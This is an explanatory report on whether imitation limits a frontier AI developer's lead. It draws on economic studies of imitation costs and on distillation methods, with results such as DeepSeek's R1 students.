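# How far copying limits an AI developer's lead: distillation, imitation and the leakage of algorithmic insights

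## What an AI lead consists of and how it could be copied

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. The leader is the developer with the most capable models at that time, and a follower is any developer trying to match it.

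A lead can help an AI developer extend it, because the leader earns more, buys more computing power and can put better AI systems to work on its research. Imitation works against this, as followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their own models on the answers its models give. If these shortcuts cost far less than the original discoveries, the leader keeps paying for progress that its rivals soon share. Economists have long studied this leakage of knowledge in other industries and call it spillovers.

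### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a neural network. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text and other data. In pre-training, they run these data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

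Post-training then prepares the base model for use. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it receives for success. RL suits mathematics and programming particularly well because software can check the result. The tasks and the software that presents and marks them form a training environment. Developers have used RL to build reasoning models, which write out their intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

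Most of the expense comes before the run that produces the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026), of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute (computing power) in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material generated by models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, also spent less than a quarter of their research compute on final runs. A follower that already knew which experiments would succeed could in principle skip many of them, which is a major reason to expect copying to be cheap.

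### Why a lead might feed on itself

Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a commercial loop at the company in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. More compute allows better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments buy more compute. By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to over $20 billion. These figures are consistent with the loop but do not prove it, since both would also have risen if investors had paid for the chips and demand had grown on its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

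In another loop, the leader can use its best models to build the next ones, possibly before anyone outside has access to them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that, by its own measurement, AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% about half a year earlier. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gives a more concrete but more modest example, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped engineers rewrite the software that serves the company's models, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%. Chan and colleagues also list factors that slow this loop, including diminishing returns to research, the compute that experiments need, tasks that are hard to automate, and the time that training runs take.

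### The parts of a lead

"Being ahead" covers several possessions, and they differ a great deal in how easily a rival can get hold of them.

| What the leader has | What it is | How a follower could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers that make up a finished model | The developer publishes them (an open-weight model), or somebody steals them |
| Outputs | The answers, code and, where visible, reasoning traces that a model produces | Any customer can collect them; training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is distillation |
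| Algorithmic insights | Methods, recipes and known dead ends that let a developer reach a capability with less compute | Papers, released models, study of a product's behaviour, staff who change employer, talk between researchers |
| Data and training environments | Cleaned text, graded examples, tasks for RL | Some developers publish theirs; outputs offer a partial substitute; otherwise the follower builds its own |
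| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that people use but cannot fully write down | People who have it move, or work alongside those who lack it |
| Compute | Chips, data centres and the power to run them | No copying is possible; the follower has to buy or rent |

Copying a model's weights reproduces the model exactly, so developers who keep their models closed sell access without releasing the weights. Customers still receive the model's outputs, and a fairly small number of these can be enough to teach a student model something useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Distillation can therefore help a developer catch up, but the report adds that it cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher model.

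Algorithmic insights used to spread mainly through publications. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that developers increasingly leave them unpublished for commercial reasons. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) had already reported that leading developers were reluctant to disclose even basic details of their models. It concluded that gains in compute efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, were by then spreading mainly through employees who switched companies.

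Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a lead would pass to others if such insights leaked. For 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. They treated whatever a developer's models achieved beyond what compute and release period predicted as its proprietary advantage, or "secret sauce". Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the top-scoring models. Proprietary advantage mattered much more among lower-scoring models, and the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small one.

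If that division is right, a follower who learned all of the leader's methods would still lack most of what puts a model at the very top. But the estimate leaves out reasoning models, the largest methodological change of the period, and relies on outsiders' guesses of the training compute for several big proprietary models. The "secret sauce" also includes the use of teacher models, so skilful distillation looks like inventiveness in these data.

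### Lag and capability gap

A follower that is "six months behind" reaches a given capability level six months after the leader. This delay is the lag. The capability gap is the difference between what the leader and the follower can do at the same moment. The lag and the gap rise and fall together only while the pace of progress stays the same.

If a follower stays three months behind the leader, the capability gap between them is whatever the leader has added in the last three months. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster than its 2026 pace about a year and a half after the full automation of AI research, if no new bottleneck appears. A follower still three months behind would then trail by about two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2026 pace, which is ten times the original gap.

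Copying shortens a follower's lag, but only so far, because a follower that knows exactly what to do still needs time to do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a follower that understands every innovation in a closed model on the day of its release. It would still have to train its own model, for perhaps three months, while the leader moved on.

### Lawful copying, broken terms and theft

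Most copying is lawful and ordinary. Companies read one another's papers, build on open-weight models within the terms of the licence, and hire one another's researchers. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may stop a researcher from disclosing specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. Researchers who leave therefore lawfully take much tacit knowledge with them.

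Training on a competitor's outputs is more contentious. Distillation is a standard way for developers to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, but leading developers' terms of service generally forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. A follower who does so breaks a contract. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models, and calls the practice industrial espionage. It also proposes legislation to clarify that such "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt.

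An intruder or dishonest employee who steals the weights or internal files acquires at once what a follower would otherwise have to learn or rebuild. Theft is limited by security and has little to do with the cost of imitation.

### The argument that copying keeps a lead bounded

The case for expecting copying to hold a leader back rests on five premises.

1. What the leader learns reaches followers. It may arrive through papers, outputs, released weights or people, or merely as proof that something can be done. Whatever the leader manages to keep inside, including models it uses only for its own research, falls outside this premise.

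2. Using that knowledge costs much less than finding it. The relevant measure is the imitation cost ratio: what a follower pays to match a capability, divided by what the leader paid to create it. A ratio of 0.1 would mean that a follower can match $1 billion of discovery for $100 million. The follower's own experiments belong in the sum, and the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai show that followers still run a good many.

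3. The flow helps followers more than it helps the leader. Epoch AI treats this as the decisive condition. If a trick doubles the efficiency of both sides, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth. Leaders copy too: they study open-weight models, read academic work and hire from poorer rivals.

4. Followers can pay for what they cannot copy. This chiefly means compute, and the sums are very unequal. By Epoch AI's estimate Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a modelling study of one leader and one follower, describes a "hardware moat", in which the leader's income buys infrastructure faster than rivals can respond. In that model the moat can keep widening the gap in incomes even where the technology itself spreads fairly freely.

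5. All this continues as capabilities grow. The premise could fail if leaders stopped selling their best models, if new capabilities came mainly from large-scale RL that outputs convey poorly, or if AI systems took over so much of the research that the leader's pace outran any copying.

If all five hold, the leader may stay ahead indefinitely, but its lead is bounded. A time lag that remains short is weaker evidence of a bounded lead than it seems, because the capability gap can still widen when progress speeds up.

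An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that "knowledge is leaky", so a leader that accelerates often pulls its competitors along. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) leans the same way about the long run, arguing that developers with modest budgets can still catch up as long as the whole field continues to share some progress. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and Mertens and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can stay dominant without better access to compute. Anthropic accepts that distillation and evasion of chip export controls have kept Chinese developers close. It says governments could close both routes and perhaps lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months, a policy that would benefit Anthropic itself.

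## The cost of copying compared with the cost of inventing

The imitation cost ratio depends on which of the follower's and the leader's costs are counted. A ratio of 1 means the leader's work saved the follower nothing. The ratio can exceed 1 because a follower may lack skills that the leader has.

The costs of both the leader and the follower should include their failed experiments, because neither could know beforehand which ones would fail. Both also pay for staff, data and the final training run. The follower's costs also include what it pays to gain access to the leader's knowledge, such as query fees or a high salary for a recruit.

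Delay is harder to include in the cost of copying. A follower that arrives a year late loses a year of sales, and that loss does not appear in any research budget, although waiting can also make copying cheaper. Reporting the lag separately is clearer than converting it into money by guessing at the lost sales.

### A worked illustration

The figures below are invented. They describe a leader that spends 100 on a new capability and a copier that has learned a lot about how the leader did it.

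| Item | Leader pays | Share the copier still needs | Copier pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 15 | All | 15 |
| Experiments | 55 | 30% | 16.5 |
| Staff and data | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| Total | 100 | | 52.5 |

The imitation cost ratio here is 0.525. Of the 47.5 that the copier saves, 38.5 comes from experiments it can skip and 9 from staff and data. It saves nothing on the final training run, because it must still train its own model. Even a copier with perfect knowledge and no other expenses would pay 15 for that run.

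The cost ratio between the same two developers can vary widely depending on what is counted. On computing power alone, the copier spends 31.5 and the leader 70, a ratio of 0.45. Excluding 20 of the leader's experiments as unrelated failures would raise the ratio to 0.66. Comparing the copier's final run with the leader's entire programme gives 0.15, which makes copying look very cheap because it leaves out the rest of the copier's spending. Comparing the two final runs gives 1. A follower that publishes only the cost of its last training run therefore reveals little about what it spent on copying.

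Copying also saves more when the leader spends a larger share of its money on search and a smaller share on final runs. Epoch AI finds that most compute at AI companies goes to experiments, partly because developers have to test whether a method that works in a small model still works in a large one. At OpenAI, as the previous section noted, final runs took only about a tenth of research compute in 2024. If the leader in the illustration divided the 70 it spends on compute in that proportion, the copier's bill would fall to about 47. If final runs instead grew to 40 of the leader's total of 100, and everything else shrank in proportion, the bill would rise to about 66.

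The 30% is the least well-supported number in the table, because no developer publishes how many experiments it avoided by using a rival's knowledge. Each additional tenth of the leader's experiments that the copier has to repeat adds 5.5 to the copier's cost.

### What economists measured in other industries

Economists discussed imitation costs long before anyone measured them. Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes the first attempt to measure them, which he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected data from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms on the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new products. Imitators had already appeared for 34 of the products, so those data came from experience. For the other 14, the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates.

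Their definition of imitation cost included applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, investment in plant and equipment, and the start-up costs of manufacturing and marketing. It also included the cost of inventing around a patent where one blocked imitation. By this definition, imitation cost an average of about 65% as much as innovation, and it took about 70% as long.

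The cost ratio varied widely around those averages. For about half of the products it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90, and for about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. In these cases the imitators' products were no better than the originals, but the innovator often had a technological edge. Mansfield attributes this edge largely to know-how built up through specialised experience, which patents do not disclose and rivals cannot easily get for a time. This tacit knowledge, described earlier, can eliminate the imitator's whole advantage.

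The time ratio is different from the imitator's lag, because imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's own applied research rather than from the launch of the innovator's product. If an innovator took 30 months and the ratio was 70%, the imitator would take 21 months. An imitator that began on launch day would arrive 21 months late, but one that had picked up the idea and started work a year earlier would arrive only nine months late.

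Using data on the same 48 products, Mansfield (1984) found in *R&D and Innovation* that the share of the innovator's costs spent on research was among the main factors explaining differences in the cost ratio, along with drug regulation and whether the innovation was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. The data also showed that industries whose products and processes were cheap to imitate tended to be less concentrated, meaning that a few large firms held less of the market. Mansfield thought this relationship surprisingly close, and it supports the idea that copying limits leaders, although the data were limited and many other things affect how concentrated an industry becomes.

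A larger survey found similar results with a different method. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business what it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The managers gave this cost as a percentage of the innovator's research and development cost, so the measure leaves out the innovator's spending on factories and marketing, which the study of 48 products had included.

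In 58 of the 127 industries with usable answers, the typical answer was that copying a major new product without a patent cost 51–75% as much as inventing it. The typical answer was 76–100% in another 40 industries and below 25% in only five. Typical unpatented products were cheaper to copy, with answers of half or less in 67 industries. In most industries, a major unpatented product took one to three years to duplicate, while a typical one took a year or less.

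A ratio of 0.1 would have been unusual in these industries, particularly for important innovations, and a new frontier model surely counts as important. But both sets of figures have weaknesses. The managers in the survey gave informed opinions, not figures from their accounts. The earlier study measured costs product by product, so it may have missed research that innovators abandoned before it led to a product. If it did, the true cost of discovery was higher and the true ratio was lower than 0.65.

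### How soon rivals find out, and what still protects the innovator

In a study published in 1985, Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms on how quickly technological information reached their rivals. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. If a project takes longer than 18 months to develop, competitors will therefore often know about it before it reaches the market.

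Rivals who know how an innovation works still have to learn to make it, which may explain how innovators coped with such rapid leakage. Levin and colleagues asked managers to rate ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Lead time, the advantage of being first, averaged 5.4 for products and 5.1 for processes. Moving quickly down the learning curve, so that experience lowers a firm's costs before rivals gain the same experience, averaged just over 5 for both. Good sales and service scored highest for products, at 5.6. Secrecy averaged only 3.6 for products and 4.3 for processes.

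Patents were less effective than their reputation suggests, averaging 4.3 for preventing the duplication of products and 3.5 for processes. Mansfield reports that, in the study of 48 products, a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and imitators had matched 60% of the successful patented innovations within four years. Drugs were the main exception. Their patents added about 30% to the cost of imitation, because without a patent a rival could work out a drug's composition fairly cheaply and start making it.

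These findings suggest that leakage alone need not destroy a lead. In most of these industries, innovators lost their secrets within a year or so and could not rely on patents, but they still profited from being ahead while their rivals did the work still needed to catch up.

### Why copying takes research of its own

The same managers rated ways of learning about a competitor's technology. A firm's independent research scored highest, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes, ahead of licensing, taking the product apart, reading publications and hiring the innovator's staff. Conversations with the innovator's employees scored lowest, at 3.6. This ranking makes more sense if a firm has to do research in order to copy than if copying is a substitute for research.

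The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this idea absorptive capacity. Levin and colleagues summarise it as the ability to use technology that others have developed, and say that firms have reason to spend on research partly to acquire it. A team that has run experiments similar to those in a rival's paper can see where the new method fits and tell a printing error from a discovery, whereas a team that has never trained a large model may not know which details matter. Mansfield similarly observes that companies and countries that spend heavily on research tend to be quick to take up technology that others invented.

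Absorptive capacity complicates the ratio, because the same experiment may help a follower both to understand the leader's method and to invent something of its own, and it is unclear how much of the experiment's cost to count as copying. One of the managers who tested the survey's questions said that finding out what a competitor had done could help his own firm's research in quite different areas.

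Two real followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, offer a rough test of the 30% in the illustration. Both used less than a quarter of their research compute on final runs, while the copier in the illustration uses nearly half (15 of 31.5). If the copier's final run of 15 were also less than a quarter of its compute, it would use more than 45 on experiments instead of 16.5, and the ratio would be more than 0.8. That probably overstates the compute needed for copying, since both companies also do original research and train models they never release. But it suggests that followers still do much more experimenting than a simple account of copying would predict.

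Economists have also tried to measure how much firms gain from each other's research. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The estimate shows that firms gain financially from leakage of research they did not pay for. But Epoch AI accepts that the figure is not directly comparable with compute or with the cost of matching a particular capability, so it cannot be used to work out whether a follower could match a leader on half the budget or a tenth of it.

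### Cheap copying and the incentive to invent

Copying could also limit a lead by discouraging the leader. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow, whose argument Mansfield restates, pointed out that a firm may have little or no reason to develop an innovation if others can imitate it for much less than it cost to develop. Suppose the leader in the illustration spent 100 and the copier 52.5. If competition drives prices down until each earns 52.5 from the new capability, the copier breaks even and the leader loses 47.5. To avoid that loss, the leader has to earn the other 47.5 before the copy arrives, or keep some advantage afterwards.

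According to Mansfield's *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Arrow reasoned that an inventor can collect the whole benefit of an invention that lowers costs moderately, but not of a more radical one. Mansfield compared what innovations earned for their makers with what they were worth to society. The gap tended to be wider for more important innovations and for those that competitors could imitate cheaply. This agrees with Arrow's reasoning, but the test covered only about 20 innovations.

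Yet firms routinely launched products that others could copy for two-thirds of the cost or less, mostly because they expected a profit even if imitators appeared within a few years. Mansfield and his co-workers studied 17 industrial innovations and found that the innovators earned a median return of 25% a year on their investment, while the median return to society was 56%. Imitators and customers took much of the gain, but enough remained to make most of the investments worthwhile.

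Leakage can also speed up a whole field. Levin and colleagues argue that, apart from its effect on incentives, leakage improves efficiency, because rivals who learn from one another duplicate less work and can build on each other's advances. They cite the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, where progress was fast and each advance rested on earlier ones, and suggest that strong intellectual property protection might have made such progress impossible.

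AI companies are exposed to Arrow's problem because they spend so much on discovery. Epoch AI describes research costs as the main reason they are not yet profitable, and notes that if followers could copy well enough to do without experiments, leaders would have less reason to run them. Leaders have nevertheless been increasing their research budgets quickly. Either they expect, like the manufacturers, to earn enough before others copy their work, or they are counting on advantages that others cannot copy.

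### Where AI differs from manufactured goods

An average of 0.65 from chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery is a useful starting point for AI, but there are good reasons to expect a different figure, with some suggesting it should be higher and others lower.

A competitor can buy a manufacturer's product and take it apart, so managers in the 1987 survey rated reverse engineering at 4.8 for learning about products but only 4.1 for learning about the processes that made them. Customers of a closed AI model get its answers but not its weights. This makes the model more like a secret manufacturing process than a product that can be taken apart, so it should be harder to copy. But a competitor can train its own model on those answers, and there is no close equivalent for a machine or a chemical.

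Complexity probably raises the cost of copying. Levin and colleagues found that duplication was very expensive in several industries where patents were weak, including guided missiles and certain kinds of industrial machinery. They presumed that this was because the products were relatively complex and so inherently expensive to reverse-engineer. A frontier model plausibly belongs in this group, because it depends on thousands of choices about data and training that its answers do not reveal.

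Every query a developer sells also uses computing power, so a follower that wants customers needs a large stock of chips even after it has trained its model. In the study of 48 products, this would have counted as plant and equipment. If both developers in the illustration had to spend another 50 on hardware to serve their customers, the ratio would rise from 0.525 to about 0.68, even though nothing about the copying itself would have changed.

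In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that secrecy and intellectual property law are unlikely to keep capable new firms out of AI for long. They expect established companies to be protected instead by their control of complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from an innovation. These include compute, the ability to serve models to customers, private training data, and information generated by users, which the developer can use to improve its model. An AI developer may learn something from every query, whereas a company that sells compressors learns little from each hour its customers run them.

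If Azoulay and colleagues are right, an AI developer could keep a lasting lead even if copying costs much less than inventing. They note that competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop well enough, but the two companies kept their customers through better execution, constant improvement and the advantages of having many users. A Google memo that leaked in May 2023 took the opposite view of AI. Its author expected open-source developers to overtake the large companies because the cost of adapting open models was falling so quickly. Azoulay and colleagues have more historical evidence, but they are forecasting from earlier industries. The memo relied on a trend in the cost of adapting models, which is only one part of what a follower needs.

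The pace of AI progress affects the value of a copy as well as its price. Most industries in the 1987 survey needed one to three years to duplicate a major innovation, and in many of them the product would still have been worth selling. A follower that took three years to match a frontier model would own something the leader had already replaced several times. Even if it paid only half the original cost, it might have gained very little on the leader.

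## How training on another model's outputs works and what it transfers

How much a follower gains from distillation depends on what it can see of the teacher and on what its own model can already do.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to move what a large, slow model had learned into a smaller one cheap enough to serve to many users. They noticed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers also carry information. An image classifier gives every possible label a probability, and for a photograph of a BMW, the probability of "garbage truck" is tiny but many times larger than that of "carrot". A smaller model trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, which it would not learn from the correct label alone.

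The network first computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer i. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature softens the probabilities, or brings them closer together. Suppose the scores for "BMW", "garbage truck" and "carrot" are 10, 5 and 1. When T is 1, the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%, so a student would learn little beyond the right answer. When T is 5, they are about 65%, 24% and 11%, and the order of the wrong answers is much easier to learn.

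The researchers ran the teacher at a high temperature on each training example and trained the student, at the same temperature, to reproduce the softened probabilities. Where they knew the correct answers, they trained the student on those too. Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which in this case has two parts:

Loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(p, q) + w × H(y, q₁)

H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ. For a given a, it is smallest when b equals a. In the first part, p and q are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities. In the second part, y is the correct answer and q₁ is the student's prediction at temperature 1. The weight w balances the two parts, and a small w generally gave the best results. Softening weakens the first part's influence by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that part by T² to compensate.

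A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on a test of handwritten digits, while a large network made 67. Training the small network to also match the large one's probabilities cut its errors to 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its resulting bias against 3s, it still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test correctly. Its only information about 3s came from the small probabilities that the large network had given to "3" for other digits.

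Each time a language model adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A student can therefore learn to match the teacher's probabilities at each position in a text. This requires the student's developer to have access to those probabilities, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that such methods also require the two models to share a vocabulary. A company that distils its own large model can usually meet both conditions, but a customer who receives only text cannot.

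### Learning from text alone

An outsider can instead fine-tune its own model, the student, on the teacher's outputs. It collects questions, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning traces the teacher's developer shows. If it can check the answers, it usually discards the wrong ones. It then trains the student to predict the saved text, token by token.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, give the loss for this kind of training:

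Loss = −Σ log P(r, y | x)

Here x is the question, r is the teacher's reasoning, y is its answer, and P is the probability that the student gives to that reasoning and answer. The sum runs over all saved examples. Training therefore makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's text. Kajitsuka and colleagues report that this is the dominant way to distil reasoning, because the probabilities of proprietary models are often unavailable and different model families divide text into different tokens.

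Text carries less information than the teacher's probabilities because it shows only which token the teacher produced, not how likely the alternatives were. Reasoning traces make up for some of this loss. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, but the trace leading to it can run to thousands of tokens and show every step, including the teacher's mistakes and how it corrected them.

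### Correcting the student's own attempts

*SODA* (2026) criticizes plain fine-tuning on a teacher's answers because it gives the student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Once the student makes an error that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a point that its training examples never covered.

On-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) developed for language models, deals with this by reversing the roles. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher then gives the probability it would have assigned to each token of that attempt. One common loss is the average, over the student's own tokens, of

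log (student's probability / teacher's probability)

The loss is high where the student was confident in a token the teacher would almost never choose. The student therefore receives a correction at each step, whereas in RL it may receive only one reward at the end of a long attempt.

The standard version of on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and a customer who buys only text cannot get them. Researchers have found several ways around this. *SODA* pairs the student's own inferior responses with the teacher's and trains the student to prefer the teacher's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a set of the teacher's responses to each question to give feedback on the student's latest attempts. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, which deals with models that operate websites, has the teacher rewrite whole responses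 so that the examples stay close to how the student already works.

| Method | What the student learns from | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | The teacher's weights or full probabilities, and a shared vocabulary |
| Fine-tuning on outputs | The teacher's answers, with traces where visible | Ordinary customer access |
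| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities for the student's own attempts | The teacher's weights or full probabilities, and a shared vocabulary |
| On-policy distillation from text | The teacher's text, used to judge or rewrite the student's attempts | Ordinary customer access |

A follower can use any of these methods to learn from an open-weight model if the two models' vocabularies match, but it has to rely on text to learn from a closed model.

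### What DeepSeek's students learned

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed test of how much one model's text can transfer to another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek trained largely through RL. The company then fine-tuned six smaller models from two open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, without any RL afterwards.

The training set held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek generated several answers to each of these problems with an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and some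 came from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model.

The table gives the percentage of problems that the four Qwen students, R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved. GPT-4o does not write a long reasoning trace. The number in each student's name is its size in billions of weights. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, MATH-500 is a set of easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains advanced science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

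| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student reached 91% of its teacher's score on AIME and 87% on the science and programming tests, with about a twentieth of the weights. The difference in running costs is smaller than the difference in size, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token.

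The transfer can be uneven. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse in science and programming. A very small model can evidently learn a method for solving competition problems, but it has less room for the knowledge that other tests require.

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32B model could have reached the same level without a teacher. It trained the same base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

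| 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly with RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation did better on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained by RL alone need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. But it added that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL, which bears on whether followers can overtake leaders.

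The costs look very favourable to the copier. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) creating the examples, which it values at $10,000. Training R1 and its precursor R1-Zero with RL took 142,000 GPU-hours, worth $284,000. An outsider would instead buy the text from the teacher's developer. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, the 4.3 billion tokens would cost $43,000, plus the cost of the discarded answers.

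These sums exclude the cost of the base models, staff and failed experiments. Alibaba and Meta had already paid for the students' pre-training, and distillation replaced part of their post-training. A follower that wants to match a frontier model needs a strong base model, either its own or one that somebody else has released.

### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, found that a much smaller set of examples can produce large gains. The figures here come from a 2025 preprint of the work, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. The researchers collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each one once. They then fine-tuned the 32B Qwen base model on all the answers, although only 85.4% were correct.

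The paper compares this student with three public models that other teams had built by applying RL directly to the same base model, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems. HMMT is another high-school mathematics competition.

| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 34.9 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 60.0 |
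| RL: DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 48.7 |
| RL: Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 20.9 | 57.7 |
| RL: SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 48.4 |

Counting problems makes the student look more efficient than it was, because each of its 920 examples contained a long worked solution from a model that had already been through expensive RL. The researchers acknowledge that the counts are not directly comparable. But the advantage is real for a follower, which does not have to pay for the teacher's training.

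DeepSeek's own 32B student started from the same base model and scored 72.6 on AIME 2024 after training on nearly 900 times as many examples. The two teams used slightly different test settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 920 examples were enough to produce about four-fifths of the improvement. If so, a leader would struggle to prevent distillation by limiting how much each customer can buy.

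The distilled student often wrote words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", as R1 does, while the models trained with RL mostly worked through a fixed series of steps, as the base model did. The student's solutions to AIME 2024 problems averaged about 14,000 tokens, against about 1,100 for the base model. Hu, Lu and colleagues link the student's way of writing to the habits of trying several approaches to a problem and monitoring whether the current one is working.

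The researchers then prevented the student from writing the characteristic words. Its scores fell but remained comparable, and it showed the same habits in other ways, which suggests it had learned more than particular words. Its science score also rose by 25 points, although every training example was a mathematics problem. A few hundred solutions could hardly have taught it that much science. More likely, they taught it to make better use of knowledge from pre-training, which would also explain why so few examples were enough.

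### Copying style without ability

Earlier attempts to copy ChatGPT had been much less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

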